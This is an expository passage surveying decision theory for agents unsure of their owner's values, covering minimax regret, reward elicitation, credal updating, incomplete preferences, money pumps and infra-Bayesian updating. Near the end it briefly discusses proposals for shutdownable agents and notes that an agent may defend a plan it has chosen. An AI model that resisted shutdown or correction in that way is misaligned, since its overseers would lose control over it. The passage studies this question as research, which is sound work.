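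Suppose tidying is worth between 0.3 and 0.8 per step and guarding is worth between 0.2 and 0.7. If the two are independent, the robot compares the lower bounds and always tidies, which guarantees 3 over ten steps. Now suppose it also knows that the two rewards add up to 1. The intervals are the same, but if tidying is worth only 0.3, guarding must be worth 0.7. Choosing between them by tossing a fair coin now gives an expected total of 5 whatever the split, while always tidying still guarantees only 3.

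Ignoring a link is safe, since it only adds reward functions to the set, but in this example it lowers the guarantee from 5 to 3 and removes the reason to hedge. Most doubts about values produce links of this kind, because one unknown affects many states. A robot that doesn't know how much its owner minds noise is unsure of the reward for every noisy action in every room, and those rewards rise and fall together.

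Rewards can also be linked over time. The alternating robot earns 4.74 in the worst case if the same candidate is right at every step. If a different candidate could apply at each step, r2 might hold whenever the robot tidied and r1 whenever it guarded, and the robot would earn nothing. Regan and Boutilier give this reason for not computing minimax regret one stage at a time in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first published in 2009). Doing so would let an imagined adversary pick new rewards at every stage, which is too pessimistic if the owner has one set of values.

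### Minimax regret as a game

Minimax regret can call for hedging even when the rewards are independent. In the terms of this section, the rule chooses f in F to minimise

max (r·g − r·f),

where the maximum runs over every r in R and every g in F. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game. The agent picks a policy f, and an adversary who has seen it picks the reward function r and the rival policy g that make f look worst.

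In the example with intervals, the worst cases for regret are the two extremes, where one task is worth as much as possible and the other as little as possible. With tidying's value listed first, the robot's regret is 6 − 0.6x at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.4x at (0.3, 0.7). The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 6, so the robot tidies with probability 0.6 and its largest regret is 2.4. Adding the link between the rewards doesn't change this result, because both extremes satisfy it.

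The game generally has infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of g and r. Regan and Boutilier handle them by constraint generation, which alternates between two calculations. The master problem is a linear programme that finds the policy that minimises the maximum regret over a short list of pairs, starting from an empty list. Because the list is incomplete, the regret it finds is a lower bound on the true minimax regret. The subproblem then finds the pair that maximises this policy's regret. If that regret equals the lower bound, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, they add the pair to the list and solve the master problem again.

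| Round | Robot's policy | Lower bound | Adversary's reward (tidy, guard) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always tidy | 0 | (0.3, 0.7) | 4 |
| 2 | Always guard | 0 | (0.8, 0.2) | 6 |
| 3 | Tidy with probability 0.6 | 2.4 | either of the above | 2.4 |

The list is empty in round 1, so any policy can be used. After two rounds, the list contains the only two pairs that matter, and the upper and lower bounds are equal.

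The subproblem is the hard part. For a fixed policy, the largest regret always occurs at a corner of R, but 50 independent intervals have 2^50 corners, or about 10^15. Regan and Boutilier represent the adversary's policy with one yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair, which turns the subproblem into a mixed-integer programme that gets slow as the number of states grows. No one is likely to find a method that is fast in every case, because Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard. Such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have long lacked them. Maxmin avoids this difficulty because its inner problem is an ordinary linear programme.

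The difficulty comes from the number of corners. If the candidate set is a short list, such as r1 and r2, the agent can find the best achievable value under each candidate by solving an ordinary decision problem, then find the minimax regret policy with a single linear programme.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that a short list of candidates no longer makes the problem tractable if the candidates also disagree about the dynamics and the policy must be deterministic. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. Each state stands for a variable in the puzzle, the action taken there makes the variable true or false, and each candidate environment checks one condition. A policy has zero regret in every environment only if it solves the puzzle, and solving such puzzles is a standard NP-hard problem.

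### Policies that are best for some candidate

The adversary's rival policy g is always optimal for the reward function the adversary picked, so it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. Regan and Boutilier call such policies nondominated. They are the E-admissible policies of the previous section, since R already includes every weighted average of its members. An agent that knows all the nondominated policies can replace the mixed-integer subproblem with one small linear programme per policy.

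Xu and Mannor had already used a single large linear programme to find the best mixture of the nondominated policies. On random problems with 5 actions and 3 to 7 states, Regan and Boutilier found that this programme took more than 100 seconds once there were more than 1,000 nondominated policies. Their own version of constraint generation took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer method. These times don't include finding the nondominated policies.

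To find the policies that are optimal for some reward function in R, Regan and Boutilier designed an algorithm called πWitness. It starts with one such policy. It then tries changing a single action in a single state, and uses a linear programme to check whether any reward function in R makes the changed policy better than every policy found so far. If one does, the algorithm computes the optimal policy for that reward function and adds it to the list. The list is complete when no such change to any policy on it passes this check.

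The number of nondominated policies depends much more on the number of unknown parameters in the reward function than on the size of the environment. When the reward depended on two features of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of nondominated policies from 3.5 to 11.3. With 64 states, going from 2 to 8 unknown rewards raised the average from 2 to 6,116 and the running time from about a second to 22 hours.

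A partial list of policies is often good enough. If the best policy on the list is within ε of the optimum for every reward function in R, using the list increases the maximum regret by at most 2ε. On problems with 256 states and 6 unknown rewards, the first 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding those policies took just under two hours, but each regret calculation after that took less than half a second. The policies can be found before anyone starts asking the owner questions.

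### Asking about rewards

The minimax regret of a set of candidate reward functions measures how much the policy could still improve with better information about values. If it is zero, the agent has a policy that is optimal for every remaining candidate and can stop asking, even if it still doesn't know the rewards.

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries such as "is r(s, a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, but the question can be posed as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Suppose the robot's owner says that tidying is worth at least 0.55 per step. If the rewards are independent, the minimax regret falls from 2.4 to 1.2. If they add up to 1, guarding can now be worth at most 0.45, so always tidying is optimal and the regret falls to 0. Links between rewards therefore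 make questions more informative, as well as making hedges more valuable.

Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest interval. The second, which they call the current solution strategy, multiplies each interval's width by the time the agent's or adversary's policy spends in the corresponding state and action, then picks the largest result. This avoids questions about rewards that neither policy would collect.

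They tested both strategies on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. A program answered the queries from a hidden reward function. With minimax regret policies and the current solution strategy, regret reached zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, and the policy was near-optimal under the hidden reward function after fewer than 50. By the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width, because this strategy's queries covered only the values that affected the choice of policy. Asking about the widest interval left only 15.6% of the width but reduced regret more slowly.

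A larger test, with 90 states and 10 actions, involved dividing computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. When maxmin policies guided the queries, the queries covered 68% of the pairs and reduced regret more slowly. The regret figures came from an approximation that can understate the true minimax regret, but regret under the hidden reward function also fell almost to zero.

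The comparison is somewhat unfair to maxmin. In both tests, Regan and Boutilier gave each state and action an independent reward interval, so the maxmin agent optimised the lower bounds and ignored the upper ones. The tests show that regret is a good guide to which questions to ask, but they provide little evidence about how a maxmin agent would do with linked rewards, which give it a reason to hedge.

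In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier moved to a more realistic problem with linked rewards. They used a model of COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. At each step, the system can wait, give a prompt, or call a caregiver, and more intrusive prompts work better but carry a larger penalty. The model has about 3,000 state-action pairs, but only 12 unknown numbers determine all their rewards.

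After each answer, the program dropped policies that were no longer optimal for any remaining candidate reward function and used the time before the next answer to look for new ones. It reduced its upper bound on regret to 20% of the initial level after about 12 queries and found an optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list of policies, it needed almost 35 queries to reach 20% and stopped improving at about 18%. Unlike πWitness, the new search algorithm gives a bound on the error at every stage, so the agent can judge how far to trust an incomplete list.

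No caregiver took part, and the simulated answers were always correct. Real people make mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier note that they may also confuse the immediate reward of a state with its usefulness for reaching other good states. An owner might rate a charged battery highly because it lets the robot work later. If the robot treats that rating as a reward, it counts the benefit twice, once for the battery and again for the work.

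Querying also assumes that the owner has an answer. In a footnote, Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as evidence that the reward lies very close to b. This is reasonable if the owner finds the two sides of the comparison about equally good. But an owner who has never settled the matter might give the same answer for a wide range of values of b, and the robot would then narrow its candidate set without grounds.

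### Later methods

*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) later made the calculations faster. It builds on πWitness but replaces its linear programmes, finding nondominated policies from the conditions on the reward function under which a policy is optimal. In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues extended the approach to problems where the transition probabilities are also uncertain.

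*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) returns to the idea of calculating regret step by step. For a single known model, a policy's regret equals the expected sum of its local losses, where an action's local loss is how much worse it is to take that action once and then act optimally than to act optimally throughout. With several candidate models, planning over a few steps at a time gives an approximation that limits how often the adversary can switch between them.

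In 2013, Paul Weng and Bruno Zanuttini proposed interactive value iteration, which uses a different kind of question. The agent knows how the rewards rank but not their sizes, and asks the owner to compare bundles of them, such as one large and one small reward against two medium ones. It asks only when it can't otherwise tell which action is better. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* improves the method by postponing questions, asking the most informative ones first, and tolerating small errors in early rounds. The average number of queries fell from 189 to 66 on the server problem and from 170 to 71 on a version of COACH. These counts aren't directly comparable with those of Regan and Boutilier, because a comparison gives different information from a bound and the agent starts out knowing the ranking.

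Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, let simulated users say which action they would take in a given state. In 50 random problems with 20 to 50 states, bound queries were much better at reducing worst-case regret, but advice about actions was better at reducing regret under the user's actual reward function. So an agent can find a good policy for its user before it can prove that the policy is good. Advice also worked better when users gave it one piece at a time, in response to the agent's latest policy. Fewer than 10 such pieces led to better policies than an average of 17 given all at once.

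The most recent of these methods, by Lutz and colleagues, takes a finite list of environments that may differ in both rewards and transitions. It searches for the best deterministic policy by fixing actions one state at a time, and abandons any partial policy whose regret must exceed the best found so far. On 13 test problems with a five-minute limit, it found the lowest regret in 11 and came within 0.01 of it in the other two. It proved its answer optimal in nine problems, while an earlier exact method did so in three. In a maintenance problem with 501 states and uncertain costs, it finished in 9 seconds, while the earlier method found an equally good policy but ran out of time before proving it optimal. The step-by-step approximation from 2020 matched the new method's regret in six of the 13 problems but did much worse in some others, with a regret of 38.9 against 12.5 in a simulated taxi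 service.

Lutz and colleagues also consider preparing several policies in advance and choosing between them once the true environment is known. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and in two of their six types of problem it removed regret entirely. Two policies, always tidying and always guarding, are also enough to give the tidy-or-guard robot zero regret if its owner will say, just before it starts, which task matters.

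They describe the restriction to deterministic policies as mild in their tests, since small sets of such policies often reach zero regret. This evidence is about sets of policies, but a robot that will never learn which candidate reward function is right can use only one policy. With r1 and r2 as the candidates, always taking the same action gives a regret of 10, while choosing by coin toss at each step reduces it to 5.

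## Learning about values and keeping to a plan

A robot that computes its policy at the start may learn something about its owner while carrying it out. For a Bayesian agent, a plan that was best at the start remains best as evidence comes in, and free information never lowers expected utility. An agent with a set of distributions over values may abandon a good plan halfway through, or give something up to avoid learning new information.

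### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the result about free information in 1967. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) sets out his assumptions. The agent has a single probability distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Exactly one of the possible answers E1, …, En is true. The information is free, meaning that learning it changes neither the options nor how good each outcome is.

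Write U(d, Ek) for the expected utility of option d given the answer Ek. An agent that chooses without asking has to pick the same d whatever the answer would have been, so it expects

the maximum over d of [P(E1)·U(d, E1) + … + P(En)·U(d, En)].

An agent that asks can pick a different option after each answer, and expects

P(E1)·[maximum over d of U(d, E1)] + … + P(En)·[maximum over d of U(d, En)].

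The second amount is never smaller than the first, because the option that was best without the answer is still available after every answer. The informed agent can always match the uninformed one by ignoring what it learned.

In the original garden with w = 0.4, for example, C is the best option and is worth 5. Suppose a neighbour who is right about the owner 80% of the time offers an opinion. If the neighbour says "use", w rises to 0.73 and the playground is worth 7.27. If the neighbour says "nature", w falls to 0.14 and the wild garden is worth 6.86. The neighbour says "use" with probability 0.44, so listening is worth 7.04 on average, or 2.04 more than choosing straight away.

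The theorem is about averages, so a particular answer can still be bad news. It also doesn't apply when knowing something changes the outcomes. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the murderer before you read a detective novel. A similar problem may arise with an owner who has never decided what the garden is for, because the assistant's question could lead the owner to form a preference on the spot and so change what the assistant was trying to find out.

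### Updating a set of distributions

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it and keep all the results. Suppose w lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and the assistant finds evidence that is twice as likely under r1 as under r2. The lower end moves to 0.46 and the upper end to 0.75, so the range shifts towards r1.

If w could start anywhere from 0 to 1, the same evidence would leave it anywhere from 0 to 1. Unless the evidence rules out r2 altogether, a small enough starting value of w will stay close to 0, however strong the evidence is. An assistant that starts in complete ignorance therefore can't learn from imperfect evidence, so someone has to exclude the extreme values of w beforehand.

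Evidence can also widen a range. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin to decide between the playground and the wild garden. The probability that the coin picks the garden that suits the owner is w/2 + (1 − w)/2, which is one half for every w. This probability becomes w if the coin lands on the playground, which is between 0.3 and 0.6, and 1 − w if it lands on the wild garden, which is between 0.4 and 0.7. The precise probability becomes imprecise whichever way the coin lands, an effect called dilation.

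Bradley and Steele show how dilation can make Good's theorem fail. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the bettor knows nothing about how they are divided between the urns. A marble is drawn from an urn chosen by a fair coin toss. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half under every distribution in the bettor's set, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

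If the bettor learns which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. A bettor who follows maxmin would then decline the bet and get nothing. A bettor who foresees this would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

### The coin in the garden

The same thing can happen with values. Suppose the only compromise available for the garden is C*, which scores (4, 4), and w can be anything from 0 to 1. The maxmin choice was to toss a weighted coin that picks the playground (A) with probability 4/9 and the wild garden (B) with probability 5/9. The table shows what the assistant can expect before and after the toss if it follows the coin.

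| Moment | Follow the coin (r1, r2) | Worst value | Worst value of C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | (4.44, 4.44) | 4.44 | 4 |
| The coin has picked A | (10, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| The coin has picked B | (0, 8) | 0 | 4 |

An assistant that applies maxmin again after the toss switches to C* whichever way the coin lands. It ends up with 4, although following the coin would have given it an expected 4.44 under either candidate. It would therefore give up as much as 4/9 of a point (about 0.44) to bind itself to the result. It would also keep to the plan if it didn't see the result. If a builder tosses the coin out of sight and starts work, the assistant still expects 4.44 from the plan and has no reason to interfere.

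The coin toss gives no information about the owner's values. A Bayesian with w = 4/9 would value both A and B at 4.44 before and after the toss, so it would be indifferent between them. The maxmin assistant changes its mind because it has lost its hedge. Before the toss, the chance of building the wild garden made up for the playground's failure under r2, but that chance is gone once the toss selects the playground.

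Tossing again doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that doesn't foresee its own behaviour would value each new toss at 4.44, just as it did the first, so it could go on tossing and never build anything.

### Three ways to keep plans consistent

One remedy is to choose a whole policy in advance and carry it out, which philosophers call resolute choice. The planning methods in the previous section compute a policy at the start and assume the agent will follow it. In the garden example, resolute choice secures the full 4.44.

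With two owners, the assistant has a clear reason to stick to the plan. Each owner accepted a risk in return for a chance, so the one who loses the toss can't fairly ask for a compromise afterwards. The case is weaker with one owner whose values are hidden. The assistant's own rule now ranks C* above the playground, so the assistant needs a reason to follow its earlier ranking instead. It is also unclear how far back "in advance" goes, since an assistant switched on just after the toss would choose C* despite knowing exactly as much about the owner. The infra-Bayesian update, explained in the next section, applies the advance view systematically by keeping track of what the agent could have expected had events gone differently.

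Some policies are easier to keep to than others. The tidy-or-guard robot could toss a coin once and then do the same task forever, or toss a coin at every step, and both policies had a worst expected value of 5. Once the single toss has picked tidying, the worst case from then on is 0, so a maxmin robot that reconsiders will prefer a different plan. If the robot tosses at every step, the same policy is still best at the start of each step, so reconsidering gives it no reason to change.

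Another remedy, called sophisticated choice, is to foresee one's later choices and plan around them. Bradley and Steele compare it to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will make him jump overboard. The assistant foresees that it will choose C* after either result, so a toss is worth only 4 to it. It either builds C* immediately or gives up some value to bind itself. It no longer makes plans that it will abandon, but it still gets less than 4.44 unless it can bind itself without giving up any value.

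The remaining remedy is to restrict which sets of distributions an agent may have. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed one such restriction, called rectangularity. It requires the set to include every combination of a belief the agent might hold after one result with a belief it might hold after another. In the garden example, the set would have to include a distribution under which the owner values nature if the coin picks the playground and values use if it picks the wild garden. Following the coin is worth 0 under that distribution, so the assistant prefers C* from the start and never changes that preference.

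This makes the assistant consistent by making it more pessimistic than is justified, since nobody believes that the owner's values depend on the coin. Regan and Boutilier raised a similar objection to computing regret one stage at a time. A rectangular set also fits only one sequence of observations, so an assistant that might learn things in a different order would need a different set.

Narrowing the set can also work. If w lies between 0.41 and 0.49, the playground is worth at least 4.1 and the wild garden at least 4.08, so the assistant follows the coin whichever way it lands. But wanting to keep a plan isn't evidence about the owner, so it can't justify the narrower range.

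### Permission to learn

Bradley and Steele think the trouble lies with rules like maxmin, which rank every option but violate the independence axiom. In the garden, for example, maxmin ranks C* above A. But it ranks a lottery that gives A with probability 4/9 and B otherwise above the same lottery with C* in place of A. The first lottery scores 4.44 under both candidates, while the second scores 1.78 under r1 and 6.22 under r2. An agent that ranks options this way will give up some reward to avoid learning whether the lottery has ruled out B, because if it learns that B is out, it will choose C* and so end up with the lottery it ranks lower.

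They prefer maximality, which gives up the complete ranking instead. Once the bettor knows which urn the coin picked, maximality permits both taking the bet and declining it, so the bettor can't predict its choice. Under the distribution that puts all the black marbles in urn X, learning is worth 1.5 if the bettor later bets only on X, and −0.5 if the bettor bets only on Y. Paying a small fee not to learn is worth slightly less than 1. Neither learning nor paying the fee is definitely better, so maximality permits both.

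Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits an agent to learn free evidence. For any distribution in the agent's set, the option that is best under that distribution after each answer is among the permitted ones. By Good's theorem, learning and then choosing those options is at least as good, under that distribution, as not learning. So there is no distribution in the set under which not learning is better than everything the agent might choose after learning. Maximality sometimes permits an agent to pay not to learn, but never requires it, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise agents can do better.

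Maximality lets the assistant keep to its plan but doesn't require it to. If the coin picks the playground, the assistant may build it. But the assistant may also switch to C* whichever way the coin lands, and doing that is worse than following the coin under both candidates.

Bradley and Steele also describe the set as a committee. Mrs Black is sure that the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr White that they are in urn Y. Each would want to learn which urn the coin picked if they alone made the later choice, but neither wants the committee to learn it if the committee will then follow maxmin and decline the bet. This picture is realistic when there are two owners, who can both want more information and still have good reason to fear what they will jointly do with it.

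### Deferring to a better-informed self

In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) looks for another sense in which imprecise agents value evidence. People defer to experts, and someone who started with your beliefs and has since learned more is surely an expert for you. So an agent could show that it values evidence by deferring to its better-informed self.

Deference can't be defined as having now whatever range of probabilities you know your informed self will have. Molinari tests this definition with a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim is true, but you have no idea. He paints over both sides, then writes the claim on the heads side if it is true and on the tails side if it is false, with its negation on the other side. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so your range for heads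 now runs from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation faces up. You know all this before the toss, so the definition would require you to give heads that range from the start, even though you know the coin is fair.

Molinari defines deference through bets instead. A bet is desirable if its expected value is positive under every distribution in the agent's set. The agent defers to an expert if, supposing the expert finds a bet desirable, the agent finds it desirable too. He proves that an imprecise agent always defers to its informed self in this sense, provided each of its distributions gives every possibility positive probability.

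The proof is easier to follow with a choice between two options, d and e. Suppose a sealed box contains e if the informed self prefers e under every distribution, and d otherwise. Replacing d with e is then a gain under every distribution, and when there is no replacement, the box is equivalent to d. So overall, the box is better than d under every distribution, as long as a replacement is possible.

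This result is consistent with dilation, because a wide range of probabilities usually leaves the informed self with no unanimous preference to defer to. For the same reason, it doesn't help a maxmin assistant. After the coin picks the playground, the assistant doesn't prefer C* under every distribution, so the box would still contain the playground. But the assistant would choose C*, and before the toss it would rather not leave that choice to its later self. Molinari accepts that supporters of maxmin may reject his notion of a desirable bet, and thinks there are other grounds for rejecting maxmin. He has shown that imprecise agents can trust what they will unanimously prefer once they know more, but not that they can trust what they will choose.

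### Elga's two bets

An imprecise agent can go wrong over a series of choices even if it learns nothing along the way. In 2010, the philosopher Adam Elga used two bets to argue that rational people must have precise probabilities. One bet pays you $15 if a hypothesis is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The other pays you $15 if the hypothesis is true and costs you $10 if it is false. You know in advance that someone will offer you both bets, one after the other. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both seems irrational whatever you think of the hypothesis.

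If the hypothesis has probability p, the bets are worth 15 − 25p and 25p − 10. The first is favourable when p is below 0.6 and the second when p is above 0.4, so anyone with a precise probability takes at least one. But if p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet is worth between −5 and 12.5 and the second between −7.5 and 10. Under maximality, the agent may refuse each bet. Under maxmin, it must refuse each bet if it considers each one on its own. The sandpit and the pond had the same structure.

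There is a good answer to this objection to maxmin if the agent looks ahead and counts the bets it already holds. If it takes the first bet, it can add the second and be sure of $5, which it prefers to the worst expected value of −5 from the first bet alone. If it refuses the first bet, it will also refuse the second and get nothing, so it takes both.

Under maximality, the agent may still refuse both bets. Defenders of the rule can reply, as Bradley and Steele do about free evidence, that it allows this outcome but doesn't require it. They can also treat the two decisions as one plan, in which case the agent may refuse either bet but not both, because refusing both is worse than accepting both for every p.

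Elga objected to this kind of reply. Suppose one person has just refused the first bet and another was never offered it. Both have the same money and evidence, and both are now offered the same second bet. Under the plan, the first person must accept it, but the other may refuse, even though they differ only in a past event that no longer affects what either can win. Defenders of plans can answer that an agent whose preferences leave a choice open needs some way to settle it, and that remembering past refusals is an easy way to avoid a certain loss.

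### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Whether past refusals should count is also central to a debate about incomplete preferences. With such preferences, the assistant ranks options only when both candidates agree, and doesn't fall back on the worst case. The standard objection is the money pump, which Bewley's inertia was meant to prevent. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) applies this objection to agents that know in advance which decisions they will face.

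Let A− be the playground with cheap surfacing that cracks and pollutes the soil. It scores (9, −1). The assistant plans to build A, but someone offers to swap A for the wild garden (B), then B for A−. The assistant can't rank A against B or B against A−, so it may accept both swaps. It would then have A−, which is worse than A under both candidates.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the assistant doesn't have to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B. This doesn't conflict with any of its preferences, because it has no ranking between B and A−.

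The rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between y and z, and the rule forbids y because y is worse than A. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if z were worse than y. But then, by transitivity, z would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have given up A for two worse options.

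Unanimity across a fixed set of candidates guarantees transitivity, but Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences violates it if the theory also says never to disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative.

Thornley was responding to the common claim in AI safety that advanced agents will maximise expected utility because any other agent would waste resources. He argues that no theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness and is not about waste, and Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness.

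### Does the rule complete the preferences?

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. In its example, two friends share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

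Before any offers arrive, John and David can sign a contract. John gives up his veto on the change from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto on the change from anchovy to pepperoni with some other probability. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, and that only a utility maximiser's preferences would last.

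Their argument depends on the friends accepting an offer only if it is an immediate improvement for both, yet thinking far enough ahead to sign a contract. Wentworth and Lorell list this mismatch among the argument's possible problems, along with the assumption that both friends expect the same offers. An agent that also looked ahead while trading could avoid the loss without a contract. For example, the assistant could swap A for B if it knew that it could later swap B for A+, the playground with a hedge.

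In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops this idea into a formal rule. The agent considers whole plans, discards any that are worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. As it acts, it also rules out any continuation that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with something worse than it could foreseeably have had, and extends the result to cases where the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

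He then argues that the rule doesn't gradually turn incomplete preferences into complete ones when the agent knows the possible offers from the start. Unforeseen offers can close some gaps in the agent's preferences. If the assistant has given up A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A−, it has to refuse, although it has no preference between A− and B.

Petersen shows that this effect has limits. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as playgrounds of varying quality and wild gardens of varying quality, and the agent can compare options only within a group. Then the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. It will never settle for a bad playground, but it can still choose either the best playground or the best wild garden.

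In the discussion beneath the article, Wentworth replies that the rule only moves the completion to the beginning, because the agent picks one of the permitted plans and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen answers that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. Offered A, A+ and B, the agent might take B on one occasion and A+ on another, yet it is equally willing to take A or B when those are the only options. The sweetening test rules out this pattern for complete preferences.

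So a complete ranking may fit everything the agent does after picking its plan, while no single ranking fits everything it might have done. The difference hardly matters for avoiding waste, but it matters more to an owner who wants the agent to remain neutral about something while it carries out its plan. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), for instance, proposes agents with no preferences between courses of events of different lengths. An agent that is free to choose either of two plans at the start may still defend the one it chose. The rule also gives an agent no reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences, since the agent loses nothing by its own standards if it comes to prefer one of two options that it couldn't rank before.

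## Unknown values inside an infra-Bayesian agent

To stick to its coin toss, the garden assistant needs a reason to take into account the garden that the coin ruled out. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, has a rule for updating beliefs that provides one. An infra-Bayesian agent works with sets of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for uncertainty about the world. Its standard form assumes that the agent knows its reward function, so the theory must be extended to cover unknown values.

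### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner does well if one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa argue that no real-world agent can count on this. The world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents, so every hypothesis the agent can compute leaves something out. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may lie outside it, and if Alice plays such a strategy, none of Bob's hypotheses describes her.

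Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, "every other bit is a 0" leaves the remaining bits open. Formally, such a hypothesis is a credal set containing every probability distribution that fits the description. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can assign ordinary probabilities to the behaviour of objects but can only narrow down the behaviour of people to a set of distributions. The agent evaluates each policy as if an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, picked the worst distribution in the set. If the environment is less adversarial than Murphy, the agent does better than its guarantee.

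An agent unsure between two such hypotheses can combine them in two ways. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls these classical and Knightian mixtures. In a classical mixture, each hypothesis has a probability, and a policy's value is the weighted average of its worst-case values under each hypothesis. In a Knightian mixture, the agent merges the sets and values a policy by its worst case over the merged set.

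### Counting branches that did not happen

Diffractor and Vanessa explain their update with a coin game. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In another, called REVERSE HEADS, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads" if the coin came up heads, and 0.5 whatever it says if the coin came up tails. The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

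After tails, it should say "tails", which helps in COPY and costs nothing in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, either word earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the choice looks like a tie. But before the toss the two plans were not equally good:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

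The plans differ in value because the tails branch contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. An agent that forgets these amounts after seeing heads can no longer tell which plan was better.

The infra-Bayesian update therefore stores them. Each member of the agent's set is a pair (λμ, b), called an a-measure, where μ is a probability distribution over courses of events, λ is a scale and b is a constant. The value it gives to a reward function f is

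λ·E(f) + b,

where E is the expectation under μ. When the agent makes an observation, it multiplies λ by the probability of that observation and conditions μ on it. It then adds to b the expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out. After heads, both environments have a scale of 0.5, and the constants are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 1 or 0.25, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 or 0.75. These are the numbers in the table, so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

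The last step rescales the set so that a constant reward of 0 has a worst-case value of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a worst-case value of 1, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. Diffractor and Vanessa call the resulting set an infradistribution. With a single a-measure, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

The agent can compute b only if it knows what it would have done on the other branches. The rule also doesn't determine how far back an agent should look, since it goes back to whatever moment the prior describes.

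### Placing the owner's values in the environment

Appel and Kosoy assume that the reward is a known function of the agent's actions and observations, as do Kosoy and Pathak, so the agent can work out its reward after every round. The garden assistant can't do this, because it can watch the playground being built and still not know how good that was.

In online discussion of the theory, someone suggested treating the human utility function as one more unknown part of the environment. An environment is then a pair (μ, u), where μ governs what happens and u is a candidate reward function. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

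the minimum, over all pairs (μ, u) in its set, of the expected value of u under μ and π.

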